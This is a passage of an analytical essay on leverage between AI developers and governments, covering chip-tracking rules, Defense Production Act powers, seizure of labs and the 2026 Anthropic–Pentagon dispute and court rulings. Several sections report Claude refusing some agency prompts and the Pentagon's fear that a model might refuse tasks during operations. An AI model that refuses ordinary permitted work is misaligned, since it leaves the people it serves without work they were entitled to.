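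The committee approved a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Location pings would count, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, though it might take about four years to do so. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that operators could move smuggled chips or bring them back before a scheduled audit. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by also visiting at random or at short notice.

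The Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, when Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act would direct the department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Officials who discovered a diversion could stop further sales to the buyer, but the diverted chips would keep working. The Act would therefore make it easier for officials to enforce a threat to withhold future deliveries, but would not let them revoke past ones.

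In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called even these tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says prototypes already run on H100 chips.

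On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. This is strong evidence that location reporting is feasible for customers who cooperate, but little evidence that it would work against smugglers who try to defeat it.

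TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence collects data without changing how the chip operates. Nvidia therefore cannot use it to turn the chip off. A chip's location also does not reveal who is using the chip over the network.

### Objections to hardware controls

A determined owner may remove the control. Petrie and colleagues propose that the enclosure erase the chip's secret keys if it detects tampering, and perhaps destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. But the owner keeps the chips in its own building and can practise on as many as it is willing to lose. Burga thinks well-funded states could defeat any such mechanism, so he opposes using these features to justify sales to China or Russia. He thinks revocable chips would be safest to sell to allied and neutral countries, where the United States has less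 need to revoke them.

It matters whether the owner has to defeat the control separately on each chip. An H100 costs about $25,000, according to Burga's figures, so if removing the control costs $5,000 a chip, a smuggler's costs rise by a fifth. If someone instead spends $10 million to find a software flaw that defeats the control on every chip, and uses it on 100,000 chips, the added cost is only $100 a chip.

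Nvidia's main public objection to built-in kill switches is that they are a security risk. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's security chief, David Reber, pointed out that its processors are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reports. An attacker who stole the credentials for an off switch might be able to disable thousands of machines at once.

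Petrie and colleagues try to reduce this danger by making the design open to inspection and by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But a chip that needs regular updates would still stop working if an attacker or a technical failure blocked the updates. A longer interval between updates gives engineers more time to fix such a failure and a customer under threat more time to find another supplier. Nvidia's objection applies much less to location reports because they can't switch anything off, although an attacker might still exploit the software that sends them.

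Buyers may also refuse a product that its seller can disable. Suspicion alone caused trouble for Nvidia, which had announced no off switch. In 2025 the company resumed sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for China to comply with US controls. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors and demanded documents about them. Nvidia denied that any existed, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

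Suppose a revocable chip would be worth 100 to a buyer if it kept working, and a rival's ordinary chip would be worth 75 at the same price. The buyer should choose the rival's chip if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the seller will disable the revocable one before it has been of any use. The seller then loses both the sale and the leverage it would have brought. A buyer without a good alternative may accept the control anyway. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. But he was agreeing to reveal where the chips were, and buyers might object more to an off switch.

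### Which bargaining results depend on the good

Nash's division, the rule for outside options and the conditions for a credible threat depend only on what each side gets from agreeing, waiting or leaving, so they apply to every good in the table. If both sides would lose the same amounts at the same times from closing an account as from stopping a shipment, the theory predicts the same terms. The argument for committing to refuse also applies to digital goods, since a developer that has deleted its only copy of a file can't supply it, just as a closed factory can't supply its products.

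The properties of the good determine how much leverage the supplier has and when. A customer with a stock of the good can endure a long dispute, so the supplier's patience matters more than it does when the good must be supplied continuously. A supplier that can withdraw what it has delivered keeps its leverage after a sale, but it must also convince the customer that it won't use that leverage after the customer complies.

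Copying can also remove a chokepoint. If a developer gives its weights to five customers, any of them can pass the file on and still have it. A state that the developer has refused then has five other possible sources, so the developer has little leverage over it. A customer that passes on a chip no longer has it, so resale can redistribute a limited supply of chips but can't increase it.

A supplier that expects disputes therefore has reason to offer a service and keep the underlying good, while its customer has reason to ask for the good itself. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon kept its models in the cloud, which should make them easier to withdraw than if the military held the weights on its own computers. But the contract may limit when OpenAI can withdraw them, and a government may have legal powers to make a supplier keep providing the service.

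## Can a government compel what a developer refuses?

A refusal creates leverage only if the other side then has to go without, and a government may be able to take what a developer won't supply. In the earlier example, a ministry gave in to a demand that left it 20 worse off because it saw a 90% chance of losing a service worth 50 if it defied the developer. Suppose the ministry can use a legal order to get the service back intact, but loses 10 through legal work and delay. Its expected loss from defiance is now only 9, so it defies. But if the service is worth only 20 once the developer's engineers stop maintaining it, the ministry loses a further 30. That raises its expected loss to 36, so it complies.

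A commitment to refuse can make punishment ineffective, but it does not protect the developer from seizure, because a government that can copy a file from a server doesn't need the developer's cooperation. The developer's leverage then depends on what the law lets the government take and how much of its value remains afterward.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industries such as steel towards military needs. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* how the Act's main powers of compulsion, in Title I, might apply to an AI developer. The priority power lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts before its other work. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. The president can also force a company to accept a contract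 that he finds it capable of performing, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that governments had barely used it since Korea. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on its limits.

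*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists a further condition, which requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute applies this condition to controls on a material's general distribution, so an order to a single developer might not need such a finding.

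President Biden used the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on how they trained and tested their models, under an executive order that has since been rescinded. That precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But a duty to report is much less demanding than a duty to supply, and Republicans criticised even the reporting rules as overreach.

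In February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein inferred that he meant Title I, and argued that whether the government could legally compel Anthropic would depend on which of several possible demands it made.

### The same model, sooner

The government might only want to receive Claude ahead of other customers. Its case would then be strong, because the priority power exists for this purpose and the developer already sells the product. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that the Act protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order, which weakens the objection that a developer short of compute would have to break promises to other customers.

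The developer could still ask the government to accept its usual terms. The regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A priority order by itself therefore puts the government ahead of other customers but doesn't necessarily remove the developer's limits on use.

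### The same model without the developer's limits

Rozenshtein thought the government most likely wanted Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits. If so, the dispute depends on whether those limits are part of the product.

The government would say that removing a developer's usage restrictions does not create a different product, because only the contract would change and the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same. It could rely on the Defense Production Act's priority power if the Commerce Department overrode the rule that lets suppliers reject orders that don't meet their usual terms of sale, or on the Act's allocation power, which lets the president set conditions.

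Anthropic would reply that it sells a service with limits and offers nobody a version of Claude without them. Another part of the regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), would support this reply, because it lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But the Commerce Department can override this rule too, without going to Congress or a court, and the developer would then have to rely on the statute.

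The Act does not clearly settle whether the government can demand something a company doesn't make. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security hold that it can. He thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and did not. Courts also apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency that claims a vast power needs clear authority from Congress. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used it against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct parts of the economy, so the doctrine is less of an obstacle here than under a vaguer law.

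Charlie Bullock, who had studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

### A retrained model

If Claude itself declined military requests, new contract terms would not be enough, and the government might order Anthropic to retrain it. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and retraining could count as development. Baker's objection and the major questions doctrine would both be stronger against this demand because it is further from the Act's ordinary use.

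The closest precedents are the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a phone used by one of two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple challenged the order, partly on free-speech grounds. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no court ruled on Apple's objections to the order. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused the government's request, concluding that it wanted him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

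Both cases arose under the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders in support of powers they already have. The Defense Production Act itself grants a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Rozenshtein still thinks courts might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product. The Brooklyn ruling supports this view only modestly, because Apple could already get past the older software on that phone and the judge's main objection was that Congress had not granted the power.

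Forced retraining also raises a free-speech question. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, an order to remove the model's safeguards would compel the company to express values it rejects. The government could answer that it is ordering a tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake the tool's output for the company's opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle extends, and no settled rule covers the training of AI models.

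A developer that received any of these orders would probably have to obey it before challenging it in court, because the Act carries criminal penalties. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. If the court declined, the government could have the model while the case lasted.

### Did Congress renew the Act?

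In September 2026, Congress initially extended the Act only from 30 September to 11 December, in a stopgap funding bill that left the Title I powers unchanged. The president signed the bill on 2 September (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). The previous extension had moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), which notes that some provisions never expire.

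At the end of November another stopgap seemed inevitable, and the White House had suggested one that could run to 31 March (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). A funding extension does not automatically renew the Act. The September law renewed it in a separate clause, and the next stopgap would need a similar clause to renew it again.

The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, once for about ten months from October 1990 and again in October and November 2025. Stalling until the next lapse would help only a developer that has not yet accepted an order, because obligations made under the Act before a lapse remain in force.

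The DPA Modernization Act would narrow Title I by letting presidents use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also extend the DPA to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the same reforms to the annual defence bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 has to start again under the new Democratic majorities. The bill's limits would protect developers less than they seem to, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own authority.

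The government still uses the Defense Production Act for the kind of industry it was written for. In June 2026, Trump invoked it to let munitions makers work together on shortages through voluntary agreements (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*).

### What a state can seize

Title I lets the government direct a company's output but does not transfer ownership. The original Act also let the president requisition property. President Truman did not use that power when he seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, because his government considered the procedure too cumbersome. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no other authority for the seizure. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953. It could grant the power again, although the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took.

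In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, assumes that a sufficiently determined government will find a legal route to seizure and asks what seizure would achieve. The government could take buildings, power supplies and chips, and hand them to a more willing company. New chip orders can take months or years to arrive, but a company that knew how to run a seized data centre might have it working within weeks. The government could move weights, training data and software even faster, but another company might struggle to use them because methods developed for one model design often don't suit another.

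A government still couldn't force researchers to supply their tacit knowledge or their effort. Tacit knowledge includes a researcher's sense of why a training run went wrong, and jhallard argues that it matters more in AI than in steelmaking because nobody has a settled method for building a better model. A government can replace a chief executive, but it can't make a researcher work 80 hours a week or do their best. American law reinforces this limit, since the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour and courts won't order employees to stay in their jobs.

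jhallard traces the consequences in a thought experiment. A government first obtains an existing model, which falls behind competitors within a few months. It then demands the latest one, finds that the model refuses some military tasks, and compels the developer to retrain it. The developer delivers, but takes twice as long as usual, because staff have stopped working late and started writing everything down to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave. Reorganising their teams slows other projects, and investors begin to fear that the government will take the company's most valuable assets. The developer can no longer raise money to pay for the compute it has ordered, so the government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and closer oversight. Customers drift away, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

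He makes clear that he invented the details, and the conclusion depends on a long chain of events. Suppose there are five events (slower work, departures, frightened investors, a bailout and lost customers), and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before. All five would then happen only about 17% of the time, though the government would suffer some of the damage even if the chain stopped partway.

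### Which uses need the newest model?

Falling behind, like losing updates, matters only for some kinds of work. jhallard accepts that armed forces often value reliability over the latest capabilities, but he expects falling behind to be a serious loss in cyberwarfare and scenario planning, where he thinks small advantages in intelligence build on one another.

A state that seized the best model but could not improve it would still have a temporary advantage. By the estimates cited earlier, open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly three to eight months, so the state would stay ahead of anyone using an open-weight model for about that long. This may be enough time for a single military campaign, but the lead would not be permanent.

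The state can also buy the next model from another developer. In the thought experiment, the resisting company falls behind and frontier development moves partly to its domestic competitors, several of which agreed in 2026 to supply the Pentagon. A researcher who leaves a coerced developer for one of them takes their tacit knowledge to another military supplier. The departure hurts the coerced company, but the state loses the researcher's work only if they go abroad, leave the field or join a company that also refuses.

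### Would the staff leave?

jhallard gives several reasons to think that important researchers would go. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Many senior researchers are already rich, and some have put principle before money, as when a group left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic. The people with the most valuable knowledge also tend to have the most job offers.

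Past disputes suggest that far more people protest than resign. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven in 2018, but according to press reports, only about a dozen resigned over it. Signing one of the open letters of 2026 was also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

Employees have much more power when almost all of them threaten to quit at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him within days. Microsoft's offer was attractive, and many employees also stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. But the board had few other ways to keep the company running, and employees who resisted their own government would have to consider what it could do to them at their next employer.

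The government has some leverage over individual researchers. Many at American developers hold work visas, and jhallard suggests officials could speed up renewals for companies that cooperate and delay them for others. They could also require security clearances for certain work and grant exemptions selectively. He warns that threatening researchers' right to work might do more damage than seizing equipment, because it would frighten people across the industry.

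Harsher states have forced skilled people to work for them. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his colleagues designed a successful bomber as prisoners. Some governments can therefore compel people to use their tacit knowledge, although a prison workshop with a defined task is a poor model for research in which nobody knows what will work next.

For an American developer, employees quietly working less hard may be a more realistic threat than mass resignation. It requires no coordination, and officials can't easily tell a team that is holding back from one that is stuck on a hard problem. That also makes it weak leverage, because a government that doesn't notice the slowdown has no reason to change its demands.

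### When AI does the research

jhallard also gives the best argument against his own conclusion. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its research, and the more it succeeds, the fewer people it will need. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. One run by 15 executives who oversee automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. A patient government could simply wait for the staff's leverage to shrink.

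This process seems to have begun, judging by developers' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervised the work. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. No outsider has verified either company's measure, and both companies have a commercial interest in appearing to advance quickly.

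If people still choose the questions and rescue failed experiments, the work stops when they stop, however much of the rest is automated. These figures therefore do not mean that a quarter of the researchers have lost their leverage. jhallard thinks the last 50 people at a company might keep great leverage indefinitely, or might turn out to be replaceable sooner than anyone expects.

Automation could also change what a government gains by seizing weights. A model that can conduct research contains some of the know-how that only people used to have, and a government that copies the model gets that know-how too. If the model could build a better successor with little human help, the government need not fall behind developers with newer models. A developer that expects this has reason to seek binding limits on the use of its models while its staff are still hard to replace.

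### An uncertain power as a threat

A government may get what it wants without seizing anything or proving its case. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Baker similarly observes that a power the government might have can be enough to get a company to agree without an order.

Suppose a developer would lose 40 by retraining its model, and thinks a court is 50% likely to uphold an order to do so. It would lose another 10 in legal fees and distraction by fighting the order. Its average loss from fighting would be 30, so it would accept any compromise with a smaller loss. It might agree to drop some of its contractual limits, even though the government had only an even chance of winning.

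The government also has a reason to leave the question open. If it issued an order and lost, other developers could ignore the same threat, but it can keep using an untested power in negotiations. A developer therefore has some reason to doubt that the order will ever come. Anthropic, at least, kept its limits despite the threat.

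## What happened when Anthropic refused the US Department of War?

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. It carried out the second threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account of the dispute in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Neither side disputed most of the facts in the order, but a month later an appeals court in Washington drew different conclusions from much the same record.

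### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

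That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would now have meant making an exception to a general policy.

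Between December and March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails stayed polite, but the argument also became public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

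Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

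Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The ban and the two designations

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

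The formal determination came on 3 March and relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power over contractors and subcontractors. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

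Civilian agencies moved faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury and the State Department soon cut off access too. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

The negotiations continued after the determination. On 4 March, a day later, Michael sent Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each statute.

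### The Pentagon's case

Commanders need to know before an operation begins that their tools will work. If a supplier forbids certain uses, somebody has to decide whether a particular use is banned, possibly while people are in danger. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to a software vendor that supported it. From the Pentagon's point of view, even an honest and well-meaning supplier is a danger, because a refusal can put soldiers at risk whatever the reason for it.

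Claude itself adds to the uncertainty, because Anthropic trains it to decline some requests and nobody can fully predict when it will. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The Pentagon argued that a later version might contain limits that its own tests would miss. During oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work in the ways the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

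The Pentagon also argued that the law should decide what the military may do, without a company adding its own rules. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either use Anthropic feared, namely mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses when the military relies on it for missions.

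Letting the contract expire might not have solved the problem, because many defence contractors build Claude into their own products. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model. The government's lawyers said this was why ordinary purchasing rules were not enough.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with an operation even if it wanted to. Once it hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what users type. A new version can replace the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it and the Pentagon has approved it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

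Anthropic defended the limits mainly on grounds of reliability and law. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems. Amodei told the Pentagon that he was describing how the models behave, not second-guessing its expertise in running operations.

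Anthropic also disputed the two incidents. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. Above all, Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but disputed that the Pentagon could treat a company as a potential saboteur for declining a contract term.

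Both sides' claims could be true. Anthropic can't enforce a contract by remote control, but the behaviour it trains into a model stays with the model wherever it runs. The model could therefore refuse during an operation without anyone at Anthropic doing anything. The likelihood of such a refusal depends on how well the Pentagon's tests would have caught it, and the government offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate, according to records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

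### Why the courts reached different results

On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it, so it remained in force while the other designation was blocked. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, which the United States was then fighting with Iran.

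The final rulings came on 27 August and 25 September. They differ partly because the statutes do.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
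| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Did not invalidate the exclusion |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 covers hidden acts such as malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken the statute's procedures. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. His explanations also changed. On 17 March he told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation, but a week later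 he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

Anthropic won only in part. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Rao joined. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority held that this manipulates the product's design and operation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute.

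The majority also relied on the incidents that Lin had found unpersuasive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people could die as a result. The majority had to decide whether that fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It therefore did not have to find that Claude had ever failed in an operation or was likely to.

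Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading Section 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as Section 3252. She wrote that Section 4713 does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The words around "manipulate" support her reading, since "sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply bad intent. The majority's best evidence is that Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713, where the older Section 3252 has "an adversary".

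On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026)). But in one National Law Review article, lawyers who advise contractors warn that the ruling could turn a power associated with hostile suppliers into one the government can use against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with its needs. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they don't show how often the court turned down similar requests.

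### Which threats did the government carry out?

The government carried out most of what Hegseth had threatened on 24 February, and then went beyond it.

| Threat or measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | Carried out under two statutes; one designation survives |
| Ban on use by other agencies | Carried out; Lin blocked it after four weeks |
| Ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Announced for all commercial activity; the government later conceded that no statute allowed this |
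| Defense Production Act order | Not carried out |
| Civil and criminal consequences for an unhelpful transition | Not carried out; Anthropic had offered to help |

Sources disagree about what happened to the $200 million agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic had suffered little harm because it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that it still had them only because of her injunction.

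The two threats in the ultimatum were hard to reconcile. The government would have used the Defense Production Act because Claude was essential to national defence, but it designated Anthropic because Claude was a danger to national defence. Lin treated this as evidence that the stated fear of sabotage was not sincere. However, a government could consistently believe that Claude was very useful and that Anthropic's control over it was unacceptable, and so want either to take away that control or to remove Claude. This tension weakens the claim that Anthropic might poison its software more than it weakens the claim that the military couldn't rely on the company's terms.

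Anthropic did not threaten to cut off the military if the Pentagon rejected its terms, and it offered to help with the transition. In the terms used here, it refused a demand without trying to coerce anyone. It also had little leverage, because it couldn't withdraw the models the Pentagon already had and other developers were ready to supply new ones. Trump and Hegseth nevertheless accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin thought they were referring to its public statements.

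### Why Anthropic could afford to refuse

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the contract was at most about 0.7% of that. A threat to cancel it would have had little effect on the company.

The designation was a much greater danger than losing the contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, including 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon. Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's maximum average annual value. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer because the contract was small, but that does not explain why it risked losing so many other customers.

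One possible reason Anthropic refused is that it expected the courts to block part of the punishment. Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from anyone affiliated with the department, and good lawyers could see that this would be hard to defend in court. Suppose the full punishment would cost $2 billion and the company saw a 70% chance of stopping it before it did much damage. Its expected loss would then be about $600 million.

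Complying would also have done Anthropic considerable harm. Its managers had told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would erode the company's founding purpose. Amodei's statement on 26 February, a day before the deadline, then tied his hands in Fearon's sense by making a retreat more embarrassing. The timing was poor for a commitment meant to prevent punishment, because Hegseth had already made his threat. The limits were older than the dispute and had been in every version of the military's terms. But Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions during the talks, and the Pentagon may have inferred that it would give up the last two under enough pressure.

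The Pentagon's assurance that compliance would spare Anthropic may have been weak too. In court, its lawyers said they feared that Anthropic could secretly change a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. If Anthropic had believed that in February, it would have had little reason to give in. But the lawyers took this position months later, and Hegseth had presented the designation as the penalty for refusing. The developers that accepted the Pentagon's standard were not designated, which suggests that compliance would probably have protected Anthropic as well, at least for a time.

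### Was the punishment meant as a warning?

Anthropic kept both limits despite the government's ultimatum, ban and designations. But its refusal did not prevent the punishment, which suggests that the government had a reason to punish the company besides making it comply.

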